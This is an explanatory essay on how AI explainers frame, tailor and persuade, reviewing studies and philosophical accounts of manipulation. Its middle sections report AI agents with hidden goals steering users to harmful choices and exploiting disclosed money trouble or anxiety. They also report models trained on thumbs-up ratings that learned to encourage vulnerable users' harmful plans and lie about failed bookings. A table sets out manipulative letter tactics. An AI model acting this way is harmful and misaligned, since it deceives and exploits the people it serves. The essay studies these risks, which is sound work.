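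The authority can describe its own figures in just as many ways. Suppose for now that the two hospitals treat equally sick patients, so that the death rates show which is safer. The system could write that survival rises from 97% to 98%, which sounds like almost nothing, that deaths fall by a third, which sounds like a breakthrough, or that deaths are 50% higher at the small unit. All three statements describe a difference of one death in every 100 operations. The percentages differ because one death is a third of the small unit's three but half of the other unit's two.

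To persuade the councillor, the system might cite the fall in deaths, since a one-point rise in survival would hardly justify 25 more minutes of travel. The anxious patient might react badly to any mention of death, so the system could tell her that 98 in 100 patients survive surgery at the larger hospital. A campaigner for the small unit could use the same figures to point out that 97 in 100 survive surgery there.

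Saying that deaths fall by a third also leaves out information. A drop from 30 deaths in every 100 operations to 20 is a fall of a third, but a reader who hears only the fraction cannot tell how common the deaths were. In 2011 Elie Akl and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared relative figures like this one with absolute figures. People understood the two about equally well but found the relative figures considerably more persuasive. An authority that tested its letters only for how well people understood them would miss this effect.

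Choosing between positive and negative wording is less reliable. In another review the same year, Akl and colleagues found that the two were, on average, about equally persuasive. McNeil's result is real, but an explainer cannot count on reproducing it every time, even with a good guess about the listener.

Responding to a frame can be reasonable, because a speaker's choice of words can be informative. In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed that people are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was full before. A patient who reads about deaths may likewise infer that the authority considers the death rate unusually high. If the system chose that word because of her profile, her inference is unfounded, and she has no way of knowing it.

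### One piece of knowledge, two uses

An explainer that knows how the patient is likely to misjudge the figures can correct for it or exploit it.

| What the explainer knows | To help her judge the closure | To get her to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| She overweights losses | Give deaths and survivors out of 100 for both hospitals | Describe keeping the unit only as lives lost |
| She defers to doctors | Point out that weighing travel against safety is not a medical question | Put the medical director's signature above the death rates |
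| She is anxious | Answer her question about her own operation first, then give the drawbacks | Tell her that she can stop worrying once she accepts the closure |
| She dislikes long texts | Put the strongest objection in the first paragraph | Put it on the fourth page |

For the first row, the helpful letter might read: "Of every 100 patients at the small unit, 97 survive and 3 die. At the larger hospital, 98 survive and 2 die." The patient can work out all the other descriptions from this one. Writing it doesn't require her profile, so the authority could put it on the generic page. The profile helps the system decide what to stress or explain further, for instance that the difference is one patient in 100.

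An explainer should be careful about which preferences it treats as errors. The patient may mind losing a familiar hospital more than she would enjoy gaining a better one, and that may reflect what she cares about. A preference that reverses when "3 die" becomes "97 survive" is harder to defend. A system could show her both versions and ask whether her view changes. If it does, she has not yet made up her mind, and the system should not treat either answer as settled agreement.

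Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a similar contrast from behavioural research. A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, while a boost improves their ability to choose for themselves. Franklin proposes that explanations of a single decision are closer to nudges, and that explanations of how a system works in general, or of what would have changed its decision, are closer to boosts. The proposal is theoretical, and the type of explanation does not by itself determine whether it helps people choose for themselves. The loan applicant in the survey by Ahn and colleagues, for example, learned what would have changed the decision but had no reason to ask about the role of her sex.

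Some researchers have deliberately biased explanations for the user's benefit. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, describe a system called Nudge-XAI (XAI is short for explainable AI). It first works out what it thinks the user should do. A second model, trained on records of how people behaved, predicts what she will do after each possible set of explanations. The system then picks the set that minimises the expected gap between the two:

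best x = argmin over x of E[ |P(user chooses d, given c and x) − P(AI suggests d, given c)| ]

Here d is a possible decision, c is the situation, and x records which explanations to show or stress. The formula has no term for the strength of the evidence, which matters only through its effect on the user. The system will therefore stress a weak argument if that brings her closer to the suggested decision.

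In one experiment, people traded virtual shares for 45 simulated days with help from a small robot. GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, had written arguments for prices rising, falling or staying level. The robot raised its voice, swung its left arm and lit up its eyes to stress the arguments the system had picked. Fukuchi and Yamada later sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they traded. The 16 whose trades followed the AI's suggestions most closely earned the most. Another 14 followed it too slowly and lost money when prices dropped, and 10 traded little but did fairly well. The remaining 11 traded against its suggestions in the first half and did worst.

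Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as a sign that the robot left people free to choose. They also suggest tailoring the nudge to temperament by making it stronger for slow users and weaker for distrustful ones. But their experiment did not test what happens when the AI is wrong. The AI's suggestions earned more than most participants did, so following them was bound to pay. In the driving simulation by Silva and colleagues, users were better off if they noticed when the advice was bad, and a system built to close the gap between user and AI would work against this. The authority's system could also sincerely classify closing the gap as being for the patient's own good.

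### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the adviser's aim is bad for the user. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

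All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help the user. The manipulative agent earned 100 points for getting the user to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good option. A third agent had the same rewards plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the purchase decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 28% with the neutral one. The abstract gives 36% for the neutral agent, so the exact gap is uncertain. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched, so a capable model with a hidden aim was enough without it.

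All three agents also had the participant's Big Five scores, and the two manipulative ones were instructed to consider the weaknesses that go with her traits. Because every agent had these scores, the experiment shows how much an agent's aim matters when it has a profile, but not how much the profile added. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem switched to harmful purchases more often, which fits the idea that they defer more readily. But the study examined many characteristics, and this association may not hold up in another sample.

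Most participants did not notice that anything was wrong. In the purchase decisions, 87% of those who talked to the manipulative agent found it helpful, as did 79% of those whose agent had the tactics. In their comments, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of a hidden motive, so the tactics may have made the hidden motive easier to notice. Nobody lost money, and the researchers had screened out people with mental or physical illnesses. Real stakes might make people more careful, but someone like the anxious patient might be more vulnerable than the people in the study.

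Newer models can pick out a weakness from a single sentence. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 language models advise a company's customers. They recorded which of two options each model recommended without instructions to favour either, then secretly told it to promote the other. One customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. The model recommended the refund every time when it had no hidden goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

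To check that the models were responding to the weakness, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with one saying the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. They measured how much the hidden goal increased a model's use of the disclosed fact as leverage, then subtracted the increase for the opposite message. Among nine models that anyone can download, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. The models did not target customers in this way for admitting they knew little or for having nobody to talk to.

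Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' anxiety or money trouble to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so making models more capable does not inevitably produce this behaviour. The study examined only what the models wrote, so it cannot show how many customers would have given in.

### Learning whom to flatter

In these experiments, someone instructed the AI to steer people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to steer people without being told to. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by things such as drugs or violence. Some of these users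 rewarded sound advice, while others, whom the researchers called "gameable", rewarded encouragement to give in.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training can reward this targeting. Suppose one user in 50 gives a thumbs-up only for encouragement and the other 49 give it only for sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 49 thumbs-up out of 50, but one that can tell the users apart can get all 50. The background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed this description.

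Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the model behaved well with nearly everyone. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this helped little even when the examples made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler tricks. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings began to talk users out of travelling instead. When the researchers let the therapist model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

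All the users in this study were simulated, and the main model is now old and was small even in 2024. The same pattern appeared in larger Gemma-2 models, and later work has supported the general concern. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. The company later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. However, that model flattered users in general rather than singling out vulnerable ones.

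*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also studied simulated users who ask whether they should do something risky. It used a language model to rewrite some of the messages so that the users seemed to want approval more than advice. Safety training either reduced or increased the harmful behaviour the models learned, depending on how the researchers had designed the setting. Developers therefore cannot assume that prior safety training will protect vulnerable users once a model starts learning from ratings.

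*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes the problem with real ratings. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question early on, but tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions, and the developers decided not to train directly on those predictions. If the authority's system learned from patients' ratings, it would be rewarded less for asking the patient what she had understood than for wishing her well at the end.

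## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Studies disagree widely on the common claim that a message fitted to its reader persuades far better than one written for everybody, largely because they compare the tailored message with different things. Suppose researchers could measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how far each of four accounts would move the anxious patient towards accepting the closure.

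| What the patient receives | Movement towards acceptance (invented) |
|---|---|
| A letter tailored to her | 9 points |
| The generic page | 8 points |
| The letter tailored to the councillor | 5 points |
| A chat with a member of staff | 4 points |

Tailoring gains 1 point over the generic page, 4 points over a letter meant for somebody else, and 5 points over a member of staff. Only the 1-point gap measures what the authority would gain by using her profile. The 4-point gap also includes the harm done by a badly matched letter, and the 5-point gap includes every other difference between a language model and a person, such as how much each can write in ten minutes.

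### A personalised AI against a human opponent

The best-known figure in this field, an increase of 81.2%, comes from comparing GPT-4 with people in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The study recruited 900 people for short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these details to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

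People who debated GPT-4 after it was given personal details about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such details. If 30 out of 100 people agreed more with their opponent after debating a human without the details, 81.2% higher odds would make that 44. The estimate for GPT-4 without the details corresponds to 34, which was not statistically distinguishable from 30. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who did not.

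The personal details therefore account only for the step from 34 to 44. The original article called this step statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. In the example, GPT-4 with the details might persuade from 34 to 54 people.

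Other researchers have read more into the result than it supports. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data, and on that basis personalises every persuasive text in its own experiment. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review based on an early version of the study, argues that personalisation was crucial because only the personalised GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans. This does not follow, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

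Older comparisons mostly found AI and people about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang's 2023 review of 121 experiments found that AI and human communicators influenced attitudes and behaviour about equally. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies of models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations between AI and humans. Results varied a lot between studies, and only one of the 12 comparisons involved a personalised AI. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 won 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters.

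### How AI now beats expert persuaders

Newer models persuade better than people, including experts, but tailoring does not seem to be the main reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. Each persuader tried to win someone over to a position on a British policy issue in a text conversation. One of the human groups was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

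| Persuader | Average movement on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

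That figure rests on only 13 group averages, and slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think of objections, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. But appealing to listeners personally did not help the human persuaders much. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

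Making many claims may partly replace tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a listener who hears more claims is more likely to find one convincing. If the authority's system gives the patient 37 points in favour of the closure, the authority does not need to know in advance that she will respond to the one about parking. They also suggest that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would fit Petty and Cacioppo's account of superficial thinking. Neither explanation requires the claims to be true. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

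In another experiment, the AI also persuaded people to donate more real money than human canvassers did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

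Research on advertising suggests the same. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first compared adverts that AI and human writers had tailored to the personality traits of openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, the adverts instead used general appeals such as authority or scarcity, and participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. That study also included pictures, so the change of strategy may not fully explain the improvement.

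### A good fit against a bad one

Psychologists often test trait matching by comparing messages that fit a person's personality with messages that do not. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook users clicked on adverts and bought the product more often when the advert matched their extraversion or openness. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software partly decides who sees which advert, so the groups who saw each advert may have differed in other ways.

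Matz and colleagues later tested whether ChatGPT could write such messages. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, they showed 1,788 people product adverts and political appeals tailored to particular personalities, ideologies or moral values. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, when chance would produce one or two. This is good evidence that matching has some effect, but the count does not show how large the effects were. Some tests included generic messages, while others only compared how different people responded to a message written for one type.

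Almog Simchon and colleagues used real political adverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, published in 2024, they selected ten adverts that had run on Facebook in the UK and had a language model estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. They then measured the openness of 440 people in one study and 804 in another, and calculated the mismatch between each person and each advert:

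mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advert's openness)|

Here z means that each score is given as its distance from the average, in standard deviations. People found adverts with a smaller mismatch more persuasive, even after the analysis allowed for some adverts being better than others. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, that matched adverts kept an advantage when people received a warning. But comparing good matches with bad ones cannot show whether a good match made an advert more persuasive or a bad match made it less so.

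An experiment can separate the two by adding a generic message. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a very different kind of person. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Readers rated the posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

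In the first study, with 658 readers, truly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised the least. Readers also rated the AI's falsely personalised posts as less persuasive than its generic or truly personalised posts, which they rated about equally. Without the generic posts for comparison, the experiment would have made true personalisation look effective, because false personalisation made posts less persuasive.

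The second study, with 642 readers, reversed this pattern. A truly personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a falsely personalised one. The human writers in this study wrote personalised posts for people like themselves, which may have improved their work, but the AI's posts were the same as in the first study. The two studies disagree and the gain was worth about a quarter of a cent per post, so it is too early to conclude that personalisation reliably raises donations.

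### A tailored message against a generic one

In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political microtargeting under favourable conditions. They tested campaign adverts on a sample of Americans, used machine learning to predict which advert would work best on which people, and checked the predictions on other people. When all the adverts promoted the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than alternatives such as showing everyone the single best advert. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies they tested, and targeting people by more than one characteristic added nothing.

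Two papers found no clear persuasive advantage from tailoring by language models, although the models' ability to write a new message for each person had seemed likely to help. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages on the spot from demographic and political details. In an experiment with 8,587 people, the messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not detectably more so than the generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial issues in the United States. Neither customised messages nor interactive exchanges clearly did better than a single generic message.

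The largest test came a little later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study that also appeared in the journal *Science*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. They personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and her written reasons for it.
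- They trained models on earlier conversations, together with information about the people who took part in them, such as age, gender and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same personal information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade this participant.

On average, personalisation moved people 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. This result does not rule out moral reframing, which has worked in smaller experiments, but someone using an AI model to persuade would apparently do better to ask for more facts. However, the methods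 that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

An election study shows how an analysis can mislead when it lacks a generic comparison. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had chatbots promote candidates to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, with about 2,300 people, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* notes that such effects are larger than video adverts usually achieve.

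In three of Lin and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots tailored their answers to preferences that participants had given. When the researchers analysed the conversations afterwards, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. But Yazan and colleagues report that a fourth experiment compared personalised answers with unpersonalised ones and found no significant difference in persuasion. A chatbot can personalise more for participants who tell it more about themselves, and those participants may already be more open to persuasion. Random assignment can separate the effect of personalisation from that openness, which is hard to do by analysing finished conversations.

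Personal touches may even make an argument less persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, 407 people first read an expert assessment of the budget, and then an AI assistant argued that the experts had overestimated the risks. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Confidence fell about seven points less when the assistant linked its arguments to the participant's work or hobbies, and friendly greetings, praise and emojis had a similar effect. An assistant that combined the personal links with the friendly style was about as persuasive as the plain one.

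Yazan and colleagues suggest that the references to people's backgrounds made the answers longer without adding anything relevant to the budget. But the estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error almost reaches zero. The style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, so the fixed arguments were evidently enough to change their minds. But when Yang and colleagues rewrote the reasons themselves to match people's criteria, agreement rose in two of three tasks.

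### Answering the reasons a person has given

So far, tailoring has mostly meant adapting a message to the kind of person reading it. A persuader can also ask the reader why she holds her view and respond to her reasons. The nurse may oppose the closure because she suspects that the larger hospital treats healthier patients. Knowing that she is conscientious and 67 would not reveal this suspicion, so a letter written for conscientious retired people would probably not address it.

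In the best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and tried to change the person's mind over three rounds of conversation, while people in a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

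Yazan and colleagues point out that every conversation about a conspiracy theory in this experiment was personalised. The experiment therefore shows that the conversations worked, but not how much addressing the person's stated reasons contributed. In a follow-up, Costello and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions and found that the effect largely disappeared when the chatbot could not use facts and evidence. In another, led by Esther Boissin, the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect apparently depended on the evidence, though another trial found that a chatbot could also argue people into conspiracy theories.

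Evidence and tailoring are hard to separate here, because a person's reason for a belief determines which facts are relevant. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seems to wave needs an explanation of the flag, not ten facts about rocket fuel.

A conversation gives a listener many chances to raise her own reasons, even if the persuader starts with no profile of her. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. Some of this may come from answering objections, but a conversation also contains more words and claims. To isolate the benefit of answering objections, an experiment would have to give two groups the same number of facts, but choose those facts in response to listeners' objections in only one group.

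This may also explain why giving the model a participant's written reasons in advance added less than one point. If she raises the same reasons in her second message, the model can respond to them even without the advance copy. A letter can't be adjusted to the reader's replies, so having the reasons in advance might add more to a single message than to a conversation.

Answering a person's reasons can also improve her understanding, which matching the message to her personality usually does not. If the system gives the nurse death rates adjusted for how sick the patients were, she learns something about the decision, and the figures may strengthen her case against it. These experiments mainly measured whether people moved towards the persuader's position, so a reply that gave someone a better argument for her original view would have counted as a failure.

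### Why the studies disagree

Tailoring has more room to improve a weak generic message. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so personal details may have helped it choose its single argument well. The models in the large 2025 study could make 25 or more claims in a conversation, so one poorly chosen argument would hardly matter. An authority with a badly written page about the closure might see a large benefit from tailoring it, but might get the same benefit from rewriting it for everyone.

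Studies also differ in which characteristics they tailor to. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that demographic details are a poor basis for tailoring unless people care about them, and that personality or moral values should work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that their experiment does not prove that AI cannot personalise effectively, since it tested one model with one kind of instruction. But richer information about people does not necessarily make tailoring more persuasive. The DeepMind chatbots with detailed psychological profiles were no more influential than those without, though they had no conclusion to promote.

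How a persuader uses personal information may matter more than how much they have. Tappin and colleagues measured which adverts had worked on which people and based their targeting on the results. GPT-4 had to predict, without such measurements, what would persuade a 40-year-old with a given education and party, and such predictions can easily become stereotypes. An organisation that records how thousands of people respond to each wording would have those measurements, so the null results from 2024 offer limited reassurance about a system that learns from its own users.

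The choice of outcome also matters, because ratings can miss a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist. Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive they found an advert, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds. In the second donation study by Caffier and colleagues, readers rated the AI's generic and personalised posts almost identically, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, although personalised posts raised more money overall. In the *Sensed but Not Told* experiments, by contrast, changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change how much they gave to charity.

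The evidence suggests that tailoring a political message to someone's traits adds little if the generic message is already good. Tailoring can help in some settings, and a bad match can do harm. The evidence is weaker for personal decisions, such as whether to accept an operation, because most large experiments concern politics.

### A small effect on millions of people

An effect of 0.43 points is too small for any one listener to notice, but an organisation that talks to millions of people may find it useful. Suppose ten million people hold opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 accepts a decision. Moving them all up by 0.43 points would take 43,000 people past 50. The number would be higher if opinions clustered around 50, and lower if most people were firmly for or against the decision.

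In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with only the basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points, which by the same calculation is 834,000 people out of ten million. Telling the model to use facts and evidence would add another 229,000. An organisation that wanted acceptance would gain much more from holding the conversation, and from filling it with claims, than from tailoring it to people's profiles. But if it already has the profiles, tailoring costs almost nothing, so it may do that too.

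Several things would reduce these numbers in practice. Participants were paid, and few people would otherwise spend ten minutes discussing a surgical unit with a chatbot. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 contests, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the gain from tailoring faded at the same rate, about 6,000 of the 43,000 would remain. In an election, the other side can also use the same methods. These limits wouldn't help much if a public consultation on the closure ended next week and only the authority had everyone's address.

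An average also gives little information about who was affected. An average shift of 0.43 points could result from everyone moving slightly, or from one person in ten moving 4.3 points and the rest not moving. A model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which gave bad advice only to the few users who rewarded it, would barely change a population average. In the 2026 contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders varied clearly with only two of 14 listener characteristics, initial opinion and knowledge of the issue. This suggests that its advantage did not depend on a small group of unusually susceptible people, but the AI had instructions to supply information, not to look for weaknesses.

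## Where clarification ends and exploitation begins

A tailored letter's persuasiveness doesn't show whether it treats people fairly, because it may persuade many people by giving good reasons or sway only a few by manipulating them. Philosophers have proposed several ways to distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion. Three accurate letters about the closure make these proposals easier to compare.

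- The simple letter gives the patient the two death rates, the saving and the longer journey. It leaves out the question of whether the two hospitals treat equally sick patients.
- The community letter tells the councillor that the savings will keep her town's clinic open. It does not claim that the authority closed the unit for that reason.
- The reassuring letter tells the patient that 98 in 100 people survive surgery at the larger hospital. It omits the 97 in 100 who survive at the small unit, and the longer journey, because the system predicts that an anxious reader will then raise no objection.

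### Influence the listener cannot see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on people's decisions. Persuasion openly offers people reasons or incentives, and coercion openly removes every acceptable alternative, so in both cases people know what is happening and can take it into account. A manipulator steers people without their noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they make decisions, and may say nothing false. Susser and colleagues regard secrecy as the only strictly necessary feature of manipulation, but they worry more about it the more closely it targets one person. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes exploiting weaknesses in the definition.

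A clear example is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt stressed or useless. Facebook called the report misleading. If advertisers did this, a teenager who saw one of the adverts would not know why it had appeared at that moment.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say exactly what has to be visible. Few smokers know the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but that hardly makes the warnings manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a roughly correct idea of why a message is there, and smokers know the government wants them to stop. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers.

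By this standard, the patient would need to know that the system left out the journey because it expected her to object, though she would not need to understand framing effects. Nobody would guess that reason from an official letter, so the reassuring letter is manipulative. The simple letter is not, so long as she knows that it is a summary and can ask for more. Whether the community letter is manipulative depends on whether the councillor realises that the authority chose the argument for her or assumes that everyone in town received it.

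Some influence seems manipulative even when it is done openly. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk uses an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father spends a weekend telling his daughter how frightened her parents will be if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues deny that such open guilt trips are manipulation. In their view, the person has been coerced if she could not resist, and otherwise has simply acted on a bad reason.

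The daughter could still have gone, so her father did not coerce her, but he did more than give her a reason to stay. Klenk grants that secrecy offers a neat way to distinguish manipulation from coercion, but concludes that philosophers need a different one. The authority's letters raise a similar problem. If the reassuring letter ended with "We wrote this to keep you calm and avoid objections," the influence would no longer be hidden, but the patient still would not know about the journey. Microtargeted adverts can also keep their advantage when people receive a warning.

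### Leading the listener astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her fall further short of them. Her beliefs should be true, and she should pay attention to the relevant ones. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters most.

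Someone can manipulate a person openly and without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her worry is real, but it has no bearing on which family they should visit.

Judged this way, the reassuring letter may bring the patient's emotions closer to the facts by calming her, if she is terrified of an operation that 98 in 100 people survive. But it also draws her attention away from the journey and the small unit's record, which she needs to consider to judge the closure. The system could have calmed her about the operation while still telling her about both.

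Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation. Whether the simple letter is manipulative by that standard depends on how the two hospitals' patients compare. If they are equally sick, leaving out the comparison does little harm, but if they are not, leaving it out hides the main weakness in the case for closure. In the community letter, the clinic is relevant if the councillor wants to know whether the closure will help the town, but a distraction if she asked why the unit closed.

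This theory has difficulty explaining pressure. A parent who buys a new phone for a nagging teenager may have no false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Noggle now answers that pressure works through a different kind of mistake, in which people give in against their own better judgement. That covers many cases, but a tired parent might also sensibly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and so make no mistake.

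Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. If the explainer's own standards count, an authority that sincerely considers the patient's worries about travel irrational does not manipulate her by leaving out the journey. If the standards are objective, as Jason Hanna argues, an honest authority could manipulate her by mistake. Noggle admits that no procedure settles what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about which emotion a situation calls for. In the case of the closure, the authority may think the loss of a local institution is irrelevant, while the councillor considers it the main issue.

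### Whether the explainer cares about reasons

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation need not bypass or damage a person's reasoning, though many philosophers have thought it must. In one of his cases, James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that a life without God would not be worth living, so James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, hoping that he will kill himself, and Jacques does. Gorin thinks James manipulated Jacques, even though the arguments may be sound and Jacques may reason carefully from his own beliefs.

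According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". James offers his cousin Jacques reasons, but he would have pushed him towards death whether or not Jacques had any reason to die. In another of Gorin's cases, which resembles the community letter, a candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to religious voters because he knows it will win them over.

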